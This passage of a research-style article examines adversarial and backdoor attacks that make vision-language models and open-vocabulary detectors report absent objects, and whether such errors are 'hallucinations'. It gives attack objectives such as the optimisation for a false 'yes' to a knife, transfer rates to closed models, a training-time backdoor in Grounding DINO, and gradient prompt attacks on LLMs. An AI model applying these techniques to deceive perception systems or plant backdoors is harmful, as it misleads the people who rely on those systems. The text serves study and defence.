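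The attack transferred unevenly between models. Pictures computed on LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's rate from 53.0% to 63.9%, a larger increase than pictures computed on Shikra itself produced. Pictures computed on InstructBLIP did not change LLaVA-1.5's rate of 59.4%. On two closed models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of false words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points. These increases are weak evidence that the computed pattern works on closed models, because random noise had raised the same measure by 5.3 points on InstructBLIP.

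The effect was larger on models with countermeasures. One of these, OPERA, penalises attention sinks while the model writes. OPERA lowered MiniGPT-4's rate on unaltered pictures from 58.1% to 43.7%, but the attack raised it to 60.8%, mainly cancelling the benefit of the defence.

The measurements are more certain than the explanation that a model names an absent object because it has stopped using the picture. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that words for absent objects receive less image attention on average because of where they occur in the text. At the same position, they often received as much image attention as words for objects in the picture, or more.

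### Making a model say yes to a knife

Yazdan Parast and colleagues wanted a chosen object. They started from pictures without, say, a knife and tried to make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it saw one. Instead of changing pixels directly, their program changes $c$, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, to reduce

$$-\log P(\text{“Yes”}\mid q,\Pi(c))+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\cos(c,e_s)\big]+\lambda_2\,\|c-c_0\|^2.$$

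Here $c_0$ is the summary of the original picture, and $\Pi$ converts $c$ into the form that the attacked model uses. Each $e_s$ is the summary of a phrase such as "a photo of a knife". The first term makes "yes" more likely, the second keeps an actual knife out of the picture, and the third keeps the result close to the original. An image generator then redraws the picture from the new $c$, with up to four attempts. If a separate detector finds a knife in the result, the program discards it.

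The changes have no pixel limit, and people can see them. In one picture, a banana's stem came to resemble the edge of a knife. In this respect the method is closer to DiffSign's posters than to an invisible perturbation.

For each of ten objects, the researchers took 1,000 COCO pictures of scenes where the object was absent but would not be out of place. They set aside the pictures for which the model already answered "yes", and the share of such pictures gives a base rate for comparison.

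| Model | "Yes" to the unaltered picture | "Yes" after the attack, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.8% | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12.1% | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 11.1% | 32.4% |

The true base rates may be somewhat lower, because COCO's annotators missed some objects. Some of the attack's successes may also be correct answers. When 40 people looked at the altered pictures for Qwen2.5-VL, 13.7% of their responses did not confirm that the object was absent. Even allowing for this, the attack had a much larger effect relative to the base rate than *Mirage in the Eyes* did.

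The attack also transferred better to other models. The pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6% of the time. The program had kept only pictures that worked on Qwen2.5-VL, so the rate for GPT-4o is equivalent to about 20% of the pictures the program started with. A visible shape that resembles a knife probably misleads different models for the same reason, while a faint pattern depends more on the details of one network.

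The form of the question matters too. It contains the word "knife", and the attack only has to change one word of the answer. These rates therefore don't show how often a model would mention the knife in a free description. (Pixel changes can also steer a description towards a chosen object. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows a model describing a tank as an ambulance, but that is a mislabelling.)

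Training Qwen2.5-VL on the altered pictures and on generated pictures that did contain the objects raised its POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2 and lowered its CHAIR$_s$ from 3.8% to 2.9%.

### Detectors that look for whatever the user names

Some newer detectors, called open-vocabulary detectors, accept any class name and draw boxes around whatever matches it. *Grounding DINO* (2023), the paper that introduced one of the best known, acknowledges that the detector sometimes reports false objects.

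In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) prompted Grounding DINO to find a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever, and it reported one with high confidence. They then prompted several detectors to find one absent class at a time. A version of LLMDet, another detector, returned an average of 2.4 false boxes per prompt at a threshold of 0.25. Standard tests had not revealed the problem because nearly all their pictures contain at least one of the requested classes.

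Ruis and colleagues trace the error to how these detectors mix the user's words into their analysis of the picture. Each part of the picture receives information from every word, weighted by how well the word matches that part. The detector turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that gave the probabilities of the 43 signs in *DARTS*. If "tractor" is the only word, its weight is 1 even for a part that shows a dog. If its score there is −3, adding a neutral entry with a score of 0 would reduce its weight to $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+1)$, or about 5%.

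The researchers therefore added neutral entries to the request and discarded any box that the detector assigned to one of them. With the threshold set to allow one false box per 20 requests for absent classes, this raised the average precision of a small LLMDet from 14.0% to 32.6%. They call these entries attention sinks as well, but here the sinks prevent false objects by absorbing irrelevant information.

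Raising the score threshold alone is less effective. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) found that Grounding DINO's boxes for absent objects could score higher than its correct boxes for present ones. Many of the high-scoring false boxes covered a large part of the picture, so they were easier to filter out by size.

Leaving a name out of the request can also cause errors. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a large version of Grounding DINO for eight classes at a time. In one case the classes included bowls, and the detector reported a vase as a bowl. For every 100 objects outside the requested classes, it reported about 52 as one of the eight. When a second model suggested names for other things in the scene, the number fell to about 11, even though the detector could still report only the eight classes. These errors are mislabellings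 of real objects, but the detector would still report a nonexistent bowl to a user who asked only for bowls.

Detectors that analyse the picture separately from the words are less affected by changes to the request. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, searched for people in forest pictures. When they asked for gloves as well as people, the average precision for people rose from 48.6% to 58.7% on GLIP, which combines words and picture early, but stayed at 58.0% on OWLv2, which analyses them separately.

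*SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines everything matching a named concept, has a separate "presence score" for whether the concept is in the picture. This is similar to objectness, except that it applies to one concept and the whole picture. Like other filters against false objects, it has a drawback. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that the presence score can suppress correct detections, for instance of camouflaged objects.

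Anyone who can choose the request can therefore make some of these detectors report false objects without altering the picture. An attacker who controls only the picture has a harder task. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes an attacker who adapts Grounding DINO for a customer and secretly trains it to react to a visual trigger. The main attacks mislabel or hide objects, and the paper reports that the method extends to creating them, but the attacker has to tamper with the training. The gradient methods used against YOLO should also work here in principle, because the scores still depend on the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask for would have to optimise the pattern over many possible requests, much as earlier attackers optimised theirs over many views.

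## Whether a forced false detection is a hallucination

Vision-language models mention absent objects even without an attacker, and researchers call this hallucination. It is partly a matter of usage whether the word also applies when a sticker makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. Whether the two errors have a common cause is a more practical question, because if they do, a remedy for one might help with the other.

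### A word with several meanings

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to a technique, not an error. Eric Mjolsness introduced the term in his 1986 doctoral thesis. In 1999, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a well-known method of "face hallucination", which turns a small, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. The program is meant to add detail that is not in the blurred picture.

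The word "hallucination" came to be used for errors mainly through work on language. In the 2000s researchers applied it to machine translation failures, and in 2017 a group at Google used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Chatbots then made it familiar to the public, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects to the word altogether, because it likens software to a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks.

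In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without any external stimulus, while an illusion is a distorted perception of something real. By these definitions, the stickers on the cupboard in Eykholt's experiment produced something closer to an illusion, because the detector was responding to a physical pattern.

### The Wired article and its readers

Simonite's March 2018 Wired article is the usual source for applying the word "hallucination" to adversarial attacks, but a Slashdot summary had already described adversarial examples as "hallucinations for algorithms" in December 2017. Encyclopedia articles cite Simonite for a narrower claim, that in 2018 "hallucination" meant the detection of nonexistent objects under attack. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* repeats this claim.

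The article's opening fits that claim, since Simonite wrote that subtle changes to images, text or audio can fool software "into perceiving things that aren't there". Its examples fit less well. In one, Google's Cloud Vision service labelled a picture of two men on skis as a dog, with 91% certainty. In another, vision software failed to detect a stop sign, which is a vanishing attack. In a third, a program transcribed an audio clip that sounded harmless to people as "evil dot com".

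None of these examples shows an object detector inventing an object. The skiers come closest, since there was no dog in the picture, but the result was a label rather than a box around a supposed dog. Sitawarin's group had described its altered logos two months before the article, but the Creation Attack did not appear until five months after it. Even so, Bio-IT World's *AI Has a Hallucination Problem Thats Proving Tough to Fix* (2018) summarised the article, on the day it appeared, as being about systems tricked into "seeing objects that don't exist".

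The linguist Mark Liberman replied within about a day, in Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018), that such errors did not need an attacker. Google's translation program produced fluent sentences from random strings of vowels, from the Vietnamese alphabet and from a single repeated Japanese character. Liberman saw this as a general weakness of such software, which often responds to nonsense far outside its training data with something that half makes sense, when it ought to recognise the input as nonsense. A reader added that ordinary sentences could be mistranslated too. A Hungarian sentence calling vizslas the aristocrats of the dog world came out in English as a sentence about aquariums.

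In May 2019 Wired published a second article, by Louise Matsakis, that rejected the comparison. It covered MIT research on the patterns that mislead image classifiers. MIT News quotes Matsakis as writing that the algorithms are "not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't". OODA Loop gives the article's title as "Artificial Intelligence May Not 'Hallucinate' After All", but the news digest ArtsJournal linked to it under nearly the opposite headline, *Turns Out AI Machines Can Hallucinate* (2019).

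### Why a score can be high when nothing is there

A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is really there only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten boxes with that score are correct. Testers can check this only on the pictures they have. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes in road pictures a score of about 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. The same detector then runs at a riding school, where the only boxes it scores at 0.9 are 100 horses reported as pedestrians. All of those boxes are wrong, so the calibration measured on road pictures does not hold there.

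Training teaches a detector to score boxes that contain objects higher than boxes that don't, in pictures like those in the training set. Its scores on other kinds of pictures are a side effect of this training.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from random pictures, mutated them, and kept whichever version a classifier scored highest for each class. Within 50 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits classified pictures that looked like static as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

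A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to mislead this way. After 20,000 generations of changing single pixels, its median confidence was 21.59%, although pictures for 45 classes reached 99% or more. With a method that favours regular shapes and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the regular pictures made some sense once a person knew the label. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A picture needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others to get a high score for that class. Even after many rounds of retraining the digit network with a separate class for such pictures, new ones still misled it.

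There is also a mathematical reason for high scores on strange input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from a common part, the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is a patchwork of linear functions. If every value of a picture $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the result eventually stays within one patch, where the raw score of class $k$ is

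$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha v_k+a_k,$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the two highest scores then nearly always grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 1.

If a two-class classifier has a gap of $0.5\alpha-1$, its confidence in the first class is 0.38 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.98 at $\alpha=10$. At $\alpha=20$ its confidence is 0.9999, even though the input resembles nothing in the training data.

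An objectness score is computed separately for each box, so it can approach 0 as easily as 1 as $\alpha$ grows. A classifier's probabilities cannot all approach 0 if they must add up to 1. This fits Goodfellow's result with random noise, where a network that could reject all ten digits gave confident answers less often, though still in most cases.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to image files, because pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this limit rules out arbitrarily high confidence. For pictures within the permitted range, Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles adversarial training. In simplified form, the network minimises

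$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big].$$

The first part is ordinary training on pictures $x$ with labels $y$. In the second part, $z$ is a picture that shows none of the classes, such as noise. Training searches near $z$ for the picture $u$ with the highest confidence $p_k(u)$ in any class, then lowers that confidence. Hein and colleagues found that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, while accuracy on the original task was about the same as with ordinary training.

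### False detections without an attacker

Detectors also report objects that are missing from the place where they would normally be. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination In Object Detection*, collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles and marked the position of 22 parts in each, including the likely position of missing parts. They trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the labels for parts that were present, and tested them on the other 2,000. In published examples, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet drew a box where a missing front wheel would have been, and YOLO v3 did the same for a missing saddle.

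| Detector | Present parts reported | Missing parts reported, anywhere in the picture | Missing parts reported, IoU of at least 0.5 with the expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% | about 20% |
| YOLO v3 | 95% | 77% | about 20% |

These rates overstate the number of invented parts, because "missing" includes covered parts, such as a saddle under a plastic bag. About 14% of all parts in the collection were covered and 19.5% were absent. The expected positions are also partly guesses by the people who marked them. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had nearly the same average precision, so this standard score did not reflect the large difference between them.

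The bicycles all stood in similar positions, so the rest of the frame was strong evidence for where a wheel should be, and in nearly every training picture the wheel was there.

Unfamiliar objects cause errors too. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 2,000 pictures that contained none of the classes they had learned. Half showed objects similar to those classes, and half showed very different objects or plain backgrounds. Every reported box was therefore an error, which the researchers call a hallucination. The table gives the number of boxes that detectors trained on driving pictures reported across all 2,000 pictures, at a detection threshold of 0.25.

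| Detector | Unchanged | With a filter | After further training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |

The filter compares each box's internal features with those of known objects and rejects boxes whose features differ too much. For the further training, Wu and colleagues added about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble the known classes and trained the detector to treat those objects as background. This lowered YOLOv10's mAP on ordinary driving pictures by only about one percentage point.

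Some of these errors are mislabellings by the definitions used for attacks, rather than objects reported where there was nothing. For example, detectors trained on driving pictures often reported horses as pedestrians. Other errors are closer to false objects. A YOLOv10 model trained on everyday photographs reported many birds in pictures with green, leafy backgrounds. Maps of the network's activity showed that it was responding to the vegetation, probably because birds in the training pictures often sat in trees.

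Such errors are easy to miscount. Wu and colleagues found that about 13% of the objects detectors reported in an older test collection did belong to known classes, so earlier studies had counted some correct detections as hallucinations.

*Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) concludes that unfamiliar input is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination. The paper examines programs that make a picture of tissue look as if a laboratory had stained it. Some of the programs' errors occurred on familiar kinds of tissue, and many unfamiliar samples came out well.

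### The case for a common cause

A false stop sign on a cupboard and a false bird in a tree look the same in a detector's output: each is a box with a class name and a high score, marking an object that isn't in the scene. Forced and unforced errors can also overlap. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could deliberately exploit unfamiliar objects without computing any perturbation. Someone who leads a horse past a detector to make it report a pedestrian has forced an error that would also happen by accident.

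Writers on language models already use "hallucination" both for errors that an attacker causes and for errors that arise without one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists adversarial attacks, in the form of invented details in a prompt, as a cause of hallucination, along with flaws in data, training and design. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "adversarial hallucination" for cases such as a model confidently elaborating on a misleading detail planted in a patient history.

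Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, propose that hallucinations and adversarial examples may be the same phenomenon. They collected common-sense questions that language models answered correctly, such as who won the US presidential election of 2020, and wrote a false answer for each. A program then replaced words or parts of words in the prompt, using the model's gradient to choose replacements that made the false answer more likely. One version of the attack changed only a few words or parts of words in the original question, while another started from random text and produced a prompt that meant nothing to a person.

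| Attack | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| A few replacements | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Meaningless prompt | 80.77% | 30.77% |

All four rates are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have involved only 26 questions. The test does show that an attacker can make a language model state a chosen falsehood, but it is weak evidence about hallucinations in ordinary use. Yao and colleagues started from questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results can't explain why a model invents answers to unaltered questions.

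Their theorem has a similar gap. It states that suitable changes to the input can make an attention block, one of the main parts of a language model, produce any chosen output. The proof replaces the internal numbers for every word in the input with those for a single chosen word. The block's output is a weighted average of values computed from its inputs, so when those values are all the same, the output equals that shared value. The argument is correct, but it places no limit on the size of the change, and it would apply equally to a model that never made an error on an ordinary question.

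### The case against

An attacker searches for an input that causes an error, whereas an unforced error occurs on an input that nobody chose for that purpose. The corresponding error rates are

$$R_{\text{unforced}}=\Pr_x\big[\text{error on }x\big],\qquad R_{\text{forced}}=\Pr_x\big[\text{some allowed }\delta\text{ causes an error on }x+\delta\big].$$

The forced rate can't be lower than the unforced rate, because an attacker can always leave the picture unchanged, but it can be higher by almost any amount. A detector might report a false object in only one ordinary picture out of a million, even though a small, deliberately chosen change to any picture would make it report one. Szegedy's digit classifiers came close to this pattern, as they withstood random noise far better than computed changes.

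The MIT research that Matsakis covered provides another argument. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. An attacker adds the patterns of another class. To test this, the researchers altered training pictures slightly towards a wrong class and gave each picture that wrong label, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered pictures much better than chance, so it must have learned something useful from patterns that people could not see. MIT News quotes Santurkar as telling Wired that "it's just that you don't see these things that are really predictive".

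On this account, a classifier that mislabels an altered picture responds to something that is in the picture, so "hallucination" is the wrong word. (*LLM Lies* borrows the contrast between bugs and features in its subtitle, but there "feature" means a basic characteristic of the model, while Ilyas and colleagues mean a pattern in the data.)

The argument separates forced from unforced errors less cleanly than it seems to. The leaves around a bird and the frame around a missing wheel are also real patterns that predict the object in the training pictures. A detector that relies on them makes errors when they appear without the object. An attacker creates this mismatch on purpose, often with patterns too faint for people to notice. It is therefore plausible that many forced and unforced detector errors arise because training rewards any pattern that predicts the object, even one that can appear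 without it.

This explanation does not fit many of the false statements chatbots make very well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the statistics of training and to the way developers score models. Some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model after basic training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

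Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and an honest admission is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points instead, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3,$$

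which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%.

The parallel with detectors concerns unforced errors. Kayhan and colleagues observe that false detections with low confidence hardly affect mAP, so developers aiming for a high mAP have little reason to remove them. An attacker's sticker works for other reasons, and a better scoring rule would not by itself remove the patterns it exploits.

### An attempt to measure a link

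Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, put both problems on one scale. Their measure compares an input $x$, written as a list of numbers, with the gradient of the model's loss for that input:

$$c=\left|\frac{x\cdot\nabla_x L}{\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x L\|}\right|.$$

The measure $c$ is 1 when the two lists point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. For language models, $x$ is the internal representation of the prompt, with its average subtracted. The researchers connect $c$ to an inequality modelled on the uncertainty principle in physics. According to their theory, image classifiers are fragile at the high extreme of $c$, and language models hallucinate at the low extreme.

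In the image tests, $c$ fell towards zero during training for pictures that the networks classified correctly and stayed higher for those they got wrong. Moving a picture along the gradient, as an attack does, usually raised $c$. In the language test, a model answered 500 mathematics problems, and other language models judged whether each answer contained confident errors. The researchers then tested how well several measures, all computed before the model began its answer, separated the bad answers from the good ones. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

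| Risk score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low $c$ | 0.69 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Small lead of the likeliest next word | 0.69 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.53 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Surprising wording of the prompt | 0.35 | 0.25–0.46 |

An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing but far from reliable, and a much simpler measure did just as well. The score of 0.35 in the last row means that prompts with predictable wording led to more errors, so reversing that measure would give 0.65. In a related test with five versions of each of 100 problems, choosing the version with the highest $c$ led to one of the best answers 83% of the time, compared with 77% to 81% for the other measures.

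These results do not establish a common cause. The image tests measured $c$ on image classifiers and the language test measured it on a language model, with different kinds of loss, so no single model was tested for both problems. None of the experiments involved an object detector, and "hallucination" here meant faulty mathematics rather than reporting an object that was not there.

The researchers also trained classifiers to reduce $c$. One kept 77% accuracy under an attack that used the usual loss, but only 1.3% under an attack with a different objective. The lower figure better measures its robustness, because an attacker can choose the objective. A second version kept at least 37% under every attack in the comparison, less than the 42% that ordinary adversarial training achieved.

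If the theory is right, the two problems lie on the same scale but need opposite fixes, because one calls for a lower $c$ and the other for a higher one.

### What a remedy for one problem does for the other

Calibration makes scores easier to interpret but does little against an attack. A common method divides every raw score by a constant before converting it to a confidence. Dividing by 2 lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.88, whether the box is the attacker's or a real object's. The boxes stay in the same order, so any threshold that keeps the real objects also keeps a false one that scored higher. Calibrating on familiar pictures also doesn't help much with unfamiliar ones, as in the riding school example.

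Abstention is more promising for unforced errors. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reports that Anthropic advises developers to let a model answer "I don't know". In 2018, when a reader who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri asked what a sensible response to gibberish would be, Liberman similarly replied that a person would say something like "Excuse me, what did you say?"

An object detector can abstain by reporting nothing, and Wu's further training teaches it to do so more often. But the decision depends on a score, which an attacker can include in the attack's objective. Sehwag's altered pictures got past a filter for unfamiliar input in this way. Wu and colleagues present adversarial training as a separate defence for a separate risk. Their further training may make an attack somewhat harder, because empty regions start with a lower objectness score. A direct test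 would run the same fabrication attack on a detector before and after the further training.

For vision-language models, there is some evidence in each direction. The attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* mostly cancelled the benefit of OPERA, a countermeasure against unforced errors. In the other direction, Yazdan Parast's training on altered pictures made unforced errors slightly rarer. The training set also included pictures that did show the objects, so the altered pictures may not explain all of the improvement.

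Hein's remedy is the clearest case of a method from one field helping in the other, since it uses a search like an attacker's to lower confidence on input that nobody has attacked. It works because the model's scores are too high on inputs the training data never covered. Robustness training would help much less when a chatbot is asked for a birthday that appeared once in its training text, because making the answer stable under small changes to the question would only make the chatbot give the same wrong date more consistently.
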